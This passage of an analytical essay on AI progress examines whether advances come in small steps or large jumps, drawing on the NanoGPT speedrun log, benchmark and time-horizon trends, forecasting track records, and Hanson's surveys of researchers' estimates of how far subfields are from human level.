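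In the first version of his post, Byrnes estimated that core methods had improved by a factor of only 3 to 5. The same commenter thought this was much too low, because Gundlach and colleagues had ablated only a handful of components. The designers of recent Chinese models had described many others, including new ways to compress a model's working memory and to train it to predict several words at once. The commenter thought one new optimiser might by itself contribute a factor of 2. Byrnes accepted some of these points and raised his estimate to tenfold. Gundlach replied in the comments that he considered several of these innovations important, but that his paper covered only 2012 to 2023. Other readers pointed out that Amodei had given a current rate, which could easily be higher than the 2018 rate because many more people now work on the problem. Byrnes, who says he has no experience of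 training language models, remained sceptical of Amodei's figure.

Efficiency figures such as compute-equivalent gain also leave out innovations that make something new possible rather than reducing the compute it takes. One example, which Gundlach and colleagues cite from Peter Barnett's 2025 paper on algorithmic innovation in leading models, is splitting a model across many chips to make very large training runs feasible. Byrnes adds methods that let a model work with much longer documents. Human-level AI will need a wide range of abilities, so these innovations may matter more than another 20% reduction in training compute.

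### The speedrun log

The best public record of small improvements is *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), a contest to find the fastest way to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight particular chips. Anyone can submit a faster version. The first entry in the log, in May 2024, took 45 minutes, and the 41st, in October 2025, took 2.345 minutes.

The log gives the time before and after each record, so it is possible to work out how large each step was. After adjusting for a change in how the organisers timed the runs, the 40 gains multiply to a factor of 19.7. The largest is 1.47 and the median is about 1.03. Their distribution is surprisingly close to that of citations on the common curve of Radicchi and colleagues:

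| Largest gains | Share of log speed-up | Share of citations, common curve |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 46% | 44% |
| Top 20% | 66% | 62% |
| Top 50% | 92% | 87% |

These figures lead to the same conclusion about Hanson's premise as the citation figures. The smallest 90% of steps account for 54% of the progress, but the smallest 80% account for only 34%. No single step accounts for more than 13%. If we again assume that human-level AI requires progress equal to 100 average-sized steps, the standard deviation of the wait is about 17% of its average with step sizes like these, compared with 10% with equal steps.

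A record doesn't always correspond to a single innovation. The largest gain combined four changes, and counting them separately would make the distribution more even. Grouping related records would make it less even. For example, the third record introduced Muon, a new optimiser, and the fourth and sixth improved it. Together, these three records made training 1.63 times as fast, which is 16% of the log total. As with the improvements to oil refining, they could be counted as one fairly large innovation or as several smaller ones.

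A large gain also needn't involve a deep idea. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified all 77 records up to March 2026, which together gave a 31-fold speed-up. It judged that shallow and moderate ideas had contributed a factor of about 21, or 89% of the total in log terms. The only idea it classed as a clear breakthrough was Muon, which developers have since used in much larger models. One of the biggest single gains, a factor of 1.43, came mostly from switching to a newly released software library.

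METR also sorted the records by where the ideas came from. Techniques that contestants imported directly from elsewhere gave a factor of 6.7, those they adapted gave 3.0, and those they invented gave 1.6. On a log scale, the directly imported techniques account for more than half of the progress. The early records are therefore a poor guide to how fast researchers find new ideas, because the contestants' methods started well behind existing knowledge and caught up quickly.

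Progress on the NanoGPT speedrun was very uneven. Between 4 October 2024 and 16 January 2025, the record fell from 31.4 minutes to under 3. Those 15 weeks produced 79% of the progress made over 17 months, measured on a log scale. The record then stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025 before falling by another 20% in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. So progress through small steps can speed up and slow down abruptly, depending on how many people are working and how much they can borrow from other work.

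Progress on the speedrun has been steadier since. In a later study, METR (2026) found that the average proportional gain per record had changed little since January 2025, and two frequent contestants suggested that a 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work. METR says it wanted a problem with regular progress because irregular breakthroughs would have made its measurements much harder, so the speedrun is not a random sample of AI research.

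The contest's rules also exclude the kinds of innovation that matter most in the other studies. Contestants can't change the data, and the target suits a small model, so an idea that helps only at large scale won't set a record. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds no strong scale dependence in the contest's results. The log is a detailed history of people refining one kind of model, and we can't use it to estimate how often they will need a new kind.

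### From gains to years

We can't infer from the sizes of these gains how quickly they add up. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho collects estimates of software progress, meaning how much better methods and better data together reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Most central estimates are that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 20 a year, but the ranges are very wide. The estimate behind the 22,000, for example, has a 95% interval from 1.5 to 64 times a year. Ho's own best guess, counting all stages of training, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

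He finds his guess of a 10-fold improvement each year hard to explain. Over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, it would imply a millionfold improvement, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Better data, including text that one model generates to train another, may account for much of the improvement. In an early example, researchers copied most of a model's abilities into a smaller one using about 3% of the original training compute. That is a more than 30-fold gain, but only if we ignore the compute used to train the first model.

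The practical importance of these differences is easiest to see in the time each rate would take to produce a 100-fold gain:

| Source of the rate | Gain per year | Years for a 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, without the two scale-dependent changes | 1.09 | 53 |
| Byrnes, core methods since 2018 | 1.3 | 18 |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, small models with fixed data | 1.6 | 10 |
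| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Amodei | 4 | 3.3 |
| Epoch AI, all stages of training | 10 | 2 |

These rates differ partly because they measure different things. But a forecaster still has to choose one or combine several, and that choice changes the forecast by a factor of more than 25. By comparison, using the speedrun's distribution of step sizes instead of equal steps would raise the standard deviation of a ten-year wait from 1 year to 1.7. Epoch AI's 80% range alone puts a 100-fold gain between 1.2 and 6.6 years away. None of these studies establishes how many such gains human-level AI would need, because how close a model is to doing a person's work can't be inferred from its loss.

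## Jumps and smooth trends in measured AI performance

Benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) come closer than loss to measuring whether a model can do a person's work. If benchmark results have risen steadily, a forecaster can extend the trend and perhaps estimate when human-level AI will arrive, but the recent past is a much weaker guide to next year if the results have risen in leaps.

### One extraordinary result

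In October 2017 Google's DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules of Go, practised against itself and reached a superhuman level in three days. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side of his 2008 argument with Hanson, who had expected AI to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised parts from many companies. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero needed neither, and its design was simpler than its predecessor's. In about two years Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than all of them. Yudkowsky had lost money betting against such fast progress. He granted that Go is a closed game, which lets a program generate its own practice, and that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI.

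Hanson answered that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, like fast sorting or linear regression. He said such tools beat people at particular tasks in many fields, but software that does broad tasks still combines many of them in complicated ways. He also made the statistical point that one huge gain is weak evidence about gains in general, and that two in a row are stronger evidence.

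Whether the statistical reply is right depends on how many other gains people have measured. Suppose the sizes of advances follow a power law with smallest size s. The standard estimate of the exponent from n measured advances is

α = n / (the sum of ln(x/s) over all n sizes x)

Suppose the measurements so far give α = 2, and then an advance arrives that is 100 times the smallest size. It adds ln 100, or 4.6, to the sum:

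| Advances already measured | α after one huge advance | α after two |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.15 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 1.85 | 1.72 |
| 1,000 | 1.98 | 1.97 |

The smaller 80% of innovations supply most of the value only if α is above about 1.76. Someone with 100 measured advances could keep Hanson's premise after one huge advance but would narrowly have to give it up after two, which is close to what Hanson said. Someone with only ten measured advances should give it up after the first huge one. In 2017, nobody had a catalogue of AI advances comparable to seismologists' catalogues of many thousands of earthquakes. Hanson was relying on evidence from other fields, and whether AI resembles those fields was the point in dispute.

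One point in Hanson's favour is that the calculation treats the huge advance as a random addition to the list, when people were discussing AlphaGo Zero because it was exceptional. A fair sample would also include the many unremarkable results of the same year.

A huge advance can also bring human-level AI closer without changing α much. With α = 2, the average advance is 2s, so 100 of them add up to about 200s. One more advance of size 100s would then account for a third of all progress so far, but would lower α only from 2 to 1.85. Another huge advance would therefore not be much more likely.

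Large language models are a candidate for the second lump. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting later under Yudkowsky's post, thought many of the same points applied to OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. A simple, standard transformer with a lot of computing power had beaten all sorts of specialised programs without extra training for their tasks. This seems to me stronger evidence than AlphaGo Zero, because Hanson's doubt was about breadth and language models handle a wide range of tasks.

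The best earlier measurements supported Hanson's view. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Grace collected performance records in six areas: logic puzzles (satisfiability problems), the board games chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, optimisation problems such as scheduling, and machine learning. Better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. The improvements were mostly incremental and formed fairly smooth curves on a scale of years. Go programs, for example, had improved by about one stone (the unit of handicap) a year for three decades. But within three years of her study, AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players, which the steady trend had not predicted.

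### Smooth trends since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from about 40 benchmarks into one number. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous one, which is about four months of progress at that rate.

The record was also above trend. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150 on the index, and Wiblin describes it as exactly on trend in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* Adding 14 points a year gives about 168 for November 2026, so Fable 5.2 was five or six months ahead of trend. When AI Impacts looked at other technologies, it counted only jumps of ten years or more.

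The rate of progress has changed more sharply than the level. Wiblin reports that the index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times faster once reasoning models arrived in September 2024. One new method seems to have sped up progress on many kinds of test at once, which is the exception to Hanson's argument that jumps in separate tasks smooth each other out.

Combining companies' results hides some of the unevenness in progress. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 speed-up happened only at OpenAI, whose rate of progress roughly doubled and whose models then pulled ahead and set the records. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled in late 2025, and its models took over the lead. The best performance across the industry clearly began improving faster in 2024, but its rate of improvement did not increase again when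 Anthropic's did.

Individual releases can still stand out. On Anthropic's version of the index, a model named Mythos brought six months' worth of progress in three, and over the following two months the rate seemed to return to normal. Wiblin attributes the jump to Mythos being much larger than earlier models, and he expects a similar one whenever a company trains a new largest model from scratch. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep fits later data quite well, but with so few models it is hard to tell a jump from an acceleration.

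The other much-watched trend comes from METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours in November 2026, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

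Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months means doubling every 4.2 months, which is a little slower. The figures don't match exactly because METR added longer and harder tasks in between, so the two measurements come from different tests.

### Benchmarks that jumped

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, so nearly 30 points depended on the software around the model.

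The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects on which an AI agent does at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for both its previous model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Steady progress can produce results like these. Epoch's index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

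1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. This makes an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Suppose ability on ARC-AGI-3 rose at a constant rate and took the score from 1% in March to 79% in November. The scores at two-month intervals would be 1%, 4%, 16%, 46% and 79%. Anyone who looked only in May and November would see a leap from 4% to 79%, although nothing had sped up.

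The choice of scale can also determine whether the latest step looks unusually large. The score on the Remote Labor Index rose by 18.5 percentage points between October 2025 and the models just before Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 then added 20.3 points, which was more than the gain over the whole previous year and 52% of the total. The odds of success rose tenfold with the earlier models and by a factor of 2.6 with Fable 5.2. If progress is measured by the logarithm of the odds, which is the natural scale for Epoch's formula, Fable 5.2 accounts for 29% of the total gain.

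Averaging across benchmarks smooths out most of the remaining jumps. If one of 40 benchmarks jumps by 78 points, their unweighted average rises by only about 2 points. Because benchmarks reach the steep part of their S-curves at different times, the average of many S-curves can be close to a straight line. Averaging could also hide a breakthrough in one important ability.

Some of the smoothness also comes from the formula's assumptions. Epoch has to estimate the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulty and steepness from the same scores, and it assumes that every benchmark has a curve of the same basic shape. Other shapes would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. Many benchmarks since 2024 also concentrate on mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, which reasoning models do best, so part of that year's speed-up may come from the choice of tests. A 14-point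 gain therefore doesn't always represent the same increase in ability.

Loss has a natural unit, but it shows a different history from the Epoch index for some of the same models. OpenAI published the log-perplexity (a form of loss) of 13 models on text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the Epoch index had also sped up sevenfold, it would have gained over 70 points by November and passed 200.

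Part of the difference arises because this kind of loss depends only on the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). It leaves out the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to solve problems and write code. If a company improves the later stage for two years and then returns to the first, its loss will fall abruptly, while its benchmark scores will rise much more steadily.

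gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up the first stage for two years, then fixed the problem and released two years of ordinary research at once. If so, many small improvements caused the jump, which looked sudden because they all appeared in the same model.

### Extrapolating the time horizon

People often use METR's trend to forecast powerful AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The arithmetic is simple. If the horizon is now 27 hours and doubles every d months, the wait for a horizon of H hours is

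d × log₂(H/27)

A work year of 2,000 hours has about 167 hours in each month. Reaching 167 hours takes 2.63 doublings, and reaching 2,000 takes 6.21:

| Doubling time | Wait for a work month | Wait for a work year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 9 months | 22 months |
| 4.2 months (from one hour in March 2025) | 11 months | 26 months |
| 7 months (METR's original trend for 2019–2025) | 18 months | 43 months |

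At METR's current rate, models would reach a work month in about September 2027 and a work year in about October 2028.

Errors in the length of the horizon have little effect on these dates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which would shift the dates by about four months either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which moves the date when the horizon reaches a work year by about two months. METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

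The longest tasks also have the weakest data. As of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. The people it timed were new to the software they worked on, and Wiblin thinks staff who knew it well might in some cases need only a tenth of the time. Dividing every horizon by ten would delay the dates by 3.3 doublings, or a year.

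Even with these adjustments, the result can't be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive. The tasks are mostly well-specified software, machine learning and security problems, which are about the best case for current training methods because a computer can check the answers. Human-level AI has to do nearly every kind of task, and the trend doesn't show how quickly AI is improving at the others.

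A 50% success rate is also a low standard for judging whether a model can replace a worker. Wiblin reports a METR rule of thumb that a model always completes about a third of the tasks at its 50% horizon, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. More attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes.

Models do much worse on less tidy work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In July 2026 Wiblin described AA-Briefcase, a new benchmark consisting of a month of work in fields like product management. The best model fully completed a task about 3% of the time.

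Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark trend with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI agents. He estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes. Benchmark-based estimates of this task length are 33 times as long for the same models.

A constant 33-fold gap would set the forecast back by only 18 months, because it equals five doublings at METR's rate. But Naam also finds that the horizon for real work grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If the gap keeps widening, adding a fixed delay to the forecast won't correct it.

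Naam's estimate may understate what the agents can do, because some of the tasks that staff give them may be impossible as described. If 15% were, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach the 80% success rate he chose. Four months is also a short period from which to estimate a growth rate.

Nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to human-level AI, and even measuring every task perfectly would not settle it. People don't do a year's work, about 2,000 hours, as one long test with a checkable answer. They get feedback, change their plans and ask for help. An AI with a horizon well below 2,000 hours might replace many workers, and one that passes 2,000 hours on software might still be unable to run a shop.

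### How forecasts turned out

If progress has been smooth, forecasts that extended the trends should have done well. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay from early 2026, revisits its author's forecast that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance of being below about 40 hours. A month after the forecast, a new model reached about 12 hours, up from five, and the essay concluded that the forecast had been too low. METR's figure in November was 27 hours. The test tasks had changed, so the comparison is loose, but the original forecast now looks good, and that conclusion was an overreaction to one large step.

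Most forecasters did worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd says it would have worked pretty well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take 6 to 18.

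| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| METR's horizon at 80% success | 6 hours (Todd) | on track in October 2026 |
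| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his own misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also treated going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as equal to going from 10% to 12%, but when scores are low it takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes.

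These are mistakes about the rate of progress and how to interpret it, which would explain why most of the forecasts missed in the same direction. Random jumps around a known rate would have made some forecasts too high and others too low. Getting the rate wrong can produce a large error even over a short period. In 20 months, a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 7-fold, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows 47-fold. Still, all the forecasts cover roughly the same 18 months, so a single speed-up could explain most of the misses. The misses show that people underestimated progress in this period, but they are much weaker evidence that people will underestimate it in the next.

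Forecasts of particular achievements could be wrong by decades. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas. Someone could have predicted the Epoch index to within six months and still missed the date of this achievement by 28 years, because the index doesn't show what score a system needs to solve such a problem. Predicting human-level AI from the index is difficult for the same reason.

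## Researchers' estimates of the distance to human-level AI

If AI advances in small steps, a forecaster needs the distance left and the rate of progress to estimate when it will reach human level. Hanson tries to get both with one question. He asks people who have spent at least 20 years in one part of AI how far their subfield has come in the last 20 years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. He also asks whether progress has sped up.

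In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson (2012) guessed that probability-related AI had come 5 to 10% of the way to human level in 20 years, with no noticeable acceleration. He had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and he made the estimate after a conference on probabilistic methods in AI. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed with him. The demonstration that impressed him most in 2012 was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences true and thought 7.9% described an important event in the video, which Hanson considered pretty good for such a hard problem.

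He added that the field had arguably slowed down over 30 years, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning was such a big advance. A 20-year window starting in 1992 just excludes that book. If progress comes even partly in large steps, the measured rate will depend a good deal on which of them fall inside the window.

### The answers by subfield

Over the next five years Hanson put the question to researchers he met at conferences, workshops and private events. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* collects their answers. The last column here extends each answer in a straight line:

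| Subfield | Researcher and year | Distance covered in 20 years | Pace | Years left from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013; Henry Kautz, 2016 | At or past human level 20 years earlier | – | 0 |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | – | 73 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | Steady | 172 |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | Slowing | 175 |
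| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | Faster | 176 |
| Probability-related AI | Conference attendees, 2012 | 5–10% | Steady | 172–372 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | Steady | 372 |
| Early human vision | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | Slowing | 374 |
| Big data analysis | David Kelley, 2015 | 5% | Faster | 375 |
| None in particular | Margaret Boden, 2015 | 5% | – | 375 |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | Faster | 376 |
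| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | Under 1% | – | Over 1,900 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,900 |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | – | Over 3,900 |

If a field covers a fraction f of the distance to human-level AI in 20 years, the whole distance takes 20/f years at that rate. That is 200 years if f is 10% and 400 years if f is 5%, including the 20 years already past. Hanson's estimate of at least a century comes from this calculation.

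AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* puts the median for Hanson's sample at 372 years from 2020. This matches Mitchell's answer, the middle one of the fifteen, which is 400 years in total minus the 20 years she was describing and the 8 between 2012 and 2020. The next shorter estimate, from the conference, is about 239 years if 5 to 10% is read as 7.5%. Several people gave that answer, but it is counted once. Counting Hanson and, say, three colleagues separately would lower the median from 372 to 239 years.

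The sample's main weakness is how it was chosen, more than its size. The fifteen people were those Hanson happened to meet, working in fields he happened to encounter. If they were a random sample of veteran researchers, the median estimate for all such researchers would lie between 172 and 376 years with about 96% confidence.

### Asking about obstacles instead of dates

AI researchers who are asked directly when human-level AI will arrive tend to say in 40 or 50 years. Hanson told AI Impacts that he distrusts these answers because they change with the wording of the question. In one survey, researchers gave roughly twice as long for when most people would lose their jobs as for when computers could do almost everything, although the job losses should follow fairly closely from that ability.

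Hanson explains this with construal-level theory, a psychological account of how people think about near and distant things. When a subject is broad and abstract, people rely on simple theories and neglect messy details. Someone who has worked on the same problems for 20 years is well aware of what still doesn't work, so he prefers to ask about those problems.

This argument is reasonable for half of the question. A specialist knows in detail what the field has achieved since 1992. But turning this into a percentage also requires knowing how far away human-level ability is. Nobody has experience of that remaining distance, so estimating it is just as abstract as estimating a date.

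Hanson also asks people to judge their field as they would have defined it 20 years earlier, so that they don't draw its boundaries around whatever went well. Without this rule, a researcher in 2016 might name deep learning, which became a large field because it worked. The rule removes this bias, and it has no drawback for a field defined by a task, such as understanding language, since success counts whichever method produced it. It works less well for a field defined by a method. If knowledge representation stalls because other methods have made it unnecessary, its slow progress is weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive.

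In the interview he added that past experience is a guide only while the problems, tools, people and incentives stay similar. The later answers already gave some reason to doubt that they would. Nobody he asked in 2012 had noticed any acceleration. In 2015 and 2016, Kelley had seen it only in the last two or three years, and Kautz and Legault only in the last five. Kautz's answer implied that language would take another 180 years, and the Transformer appeared a year later. It would be hard to argue today that nearly 90% of the distance to human-level language ability remains.

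### The same question in a larger survey

The 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI put a similar question to machine learning researchers. It asked which area they had worked in longest, and for how long. It then defined three levels of progress: A was where the area stood when they started, B was where it stood now, and C was where software would have roughly human-level ability at the tasks the area studies. Respondents estimated

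f = (B − A)/(C − A)

AI Impacts divided each person's years in the field by f, the fraction of the distance to human level covered in that time, then subtracted the years already worked and the four years from 2016 to 2020. It left out areas that had already reached human level and used 107 of the 111 responses. The median date was 2056. That is 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of the figure for Hanson's sample.

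Hanson suggested that experience might explain the difference, since he had asked only people with at least 20 years in their field. The survey supports him up to a point:

| Time in the subfield | Responses | Median years left from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |
| Everyone | 107 | 36 |

Restricting the survey to veterans closes about three-fifths of the gap on a log scale, though only eight people qualify. The choice of fields could explain the rest. The 2016 survey covered only machine learning researchers, none of whom worked on analogical reasoning or knowledge representation.

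Newcomers may estimate a shorter time to human-level AI because they overrate the progress they have seen, or because most of the progress is recent. Recent progress would produce a large gap between newcomers' and veterans' estimates even if everyone judged it perfectly. Suppose a field made no progress for 20 years and then covered 10% of the distance in five. A researcher who arrived five years ago calculates 5/0.1, or 50 years in total, with 45 to go. A colleague who arrived 25 years ago has seen the same progress but calculates 250 years in total, with 225 to go. Both describe the past correctly, but the newcomer's estimate is the better guide if the recent pace continues.

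Two-thirds of the respondents said progress in their area was accelerating, so this probably explains much of the difference. It doesn't show that the newcomers are right about the future, because a burst of progress can end. A veteran who has seen several booms has reason to average over them.

The survey also allows a rough check on Hanson's claim that close-up questions produce longer forecasts. The researchers also estimated directly when there would be a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence, and their median answer was 40 years from 2016, or 2056. The question about progress implies the same date, so asking these researchers about distances instead of dates made no difference to the median. Other ways of asking about dates gave less consistent results.

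One result supports Hanson's idea that people are more optimistic about broad subjects. People who named machine learning as a whole gave answers implying a median of 32 years, against 44 for people who named a narrow subfield. The first figure should be at least as large as the second, because human-level machine learning in general should require human-level performance in each part of it. But this effect is only 12 years, while the difference between newcomers and veterans is over a century. Hanson's choice of respondents therefore seems to explain much more of the gap between 36 and 372 years than the way he asked the question.

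### When progress isn't a straight line

All these extrapolations assume that a field covers the same share of the distance in every period. If the quantity people have in mind instead doubles every four years, going from 5% to 100% takes about 17 years, because a 20-fold increase is 4.3 doublings. Linear extrapolation gives 380 years for the same increase.

Whether the answers are compatible with growth like this depends on what the respondents noticed. Let d be the doubling time, f the share covered in the last 20 years, and r = 2^(20/d) the growth over that period. If growth continues at the same rate, the years left are

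d × log₂[(1 + (r − 1)/f)/r]

With this kind of growth, a field also covers more ground in its second decade than in its first:

| Doubling time | Second decade's progress, relative to the first | Years left if f = 5% | Years left if f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 5.7 times | 17 | 13 |
| 10 years | 2 times | 39 | 30 |
| 24 years | 1.33 times | 77 | 55 |
| 50 years | 1.15 times | 124 | 83 |
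| 100 years | 1.07 times | 179 | 111 |
| No growth in the rate | the same | 380 | 180 |

The first row is hard to reconcile with what people told Hanson in 2012. They reported no noticeable acceleration, and they would have noticed a field moving almost six times as fast in its second decade. Anyone who takes the 5% literally should take that report seriously too. But the straight line assumes no acceleration at all, even acceleration too small to notice. A second decade 15% more productive than the first would be almost impossible to detect from memory, and it cuts the wait from 380 years to 124.

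The 24-year row is a particular problem for Hanson. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that the world finds innovations at a rate roughly proportional to the size of its economy, which has doubled about every 24 years since 1980. If AI is an ordinary case of innovation and needs a fixed number of small innovations, they should arrive faster as the economy grows. His 5 to 10% would then mean 55 to 77 more years of growth at that rate. To reach several centuries, he has to assume that each doubling of the economy brings about the same amount of progress in AI, so that later improvements take more innovations than earlier ones. That may be true, but it is an extra assumption that the survey answers don't establish.

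Computing power raises a similar problem. If the amount available to AI researchers grew a thousandfold during the 20 years they were describing, extending the straight line for another 380 years at the same rate of growth would require a further increase by a factor of 10⁵⁷. Nothing on Earth could supply that, and evolution produced human brains with vastly less computation. So the conditions that gave 5% in 20 years cannot last another 380. If growth in computing power slows and progress depends on it, human-level AI could arrive even later than the line suggests. If most of the visible ability comes with the last few tenfold increases in computing power, it could arrive centuries sooner.

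### What the percentages measure

These estimates are uncertain partly because "5% of the distance" has no unit. A researcher might be thinking of the share of problems solved, the fall in error rates, or the number of ideas still missing. A straight-line extrapolation can be right even when growth is exponential, if distance is measured in factors of ten. Suppose human-level ability requires a 10²⁰-fold improvement in some quantity, and the last 20 years brought a tenfold one. Measured in factors of ten, the field has come 5% of the way, and at the same exponential rate the rest will take 380 years. Measured in raw amounts, the same progress is practically zero. The survey didn't ask people which scale they were using, and they may not have known.

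The two answers about language suggest how loose the judgements are. Cardie said 20% in 2013 and Kautz said 10% in 2016, which imply totals of 100 and 200 years. Peter Norvig of Google, whom Hanson asked in 2014, didn't give a single number, and his answer shows that the distance to human level can vary widely within a field. He said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable, that answering harder questions had far to go, and that search engines had far surpassed people at finding relevant pages.

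Estimates of the distance also depend on whether people judge a system by what it can do or by how much it would have to change to reach human level. In Hanson's own account of human origins, modest changes to an ape's brain led to language and civilisation. Someone judging by achievements would have put chimpanzees nowhere near 90% of the way to humans, while someone who could count the remaining changes might have put them very close. Researchers mostly see achievements, so their percentages may stay low until human-level AI is quite near.

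### The slowest subfields

AI Impacts converted the answers into a date for human-level AI by assuming that it arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. The usual definition is stricter, since it would exclude an AI that was very bad at half of the subfields. Hanson thinks human-level AI probably requires human-level ability in most subfields, which would take longer than reaching it in the typical one.

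If progress follows a straight line, requiring human-level ability in four-fifths of the fields instead of half hardly changes the forecast, but requiring it in all of them multiplies the forecast by ten. Twelve of Hanson's fifteen answers imply human level within 376 years of 2020, while the thirteenth implies more than 1,900 years and the last more than 3,900. Whether "nearly every task" includes picking up unfamiliar objects, or giving explanations that people can follow, would then affect the forecast more than anything else in the survey.

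Those extreme figures assume that each field will continue at its past pace without help from other fields, which is the least believable part of the extrapolation. Dollar thought robotic grasping had come less than 1% of the way to human level, but he had also seen noticeable acceleration. Methods developed for one task now often transfer to others, so a slow field may catch up suddenly by borrowing them. But progress in one field doesn't always help others. Constraint satisfaction was at or past human level in the 1990s, and that did very little for the rest of AI. The slowest fields are a good reason to expect human-level AI some time after AI becomes impressive at most things, but we can't tell from them whether the gap will be five years or a thousand.

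### Hanson's current estimate

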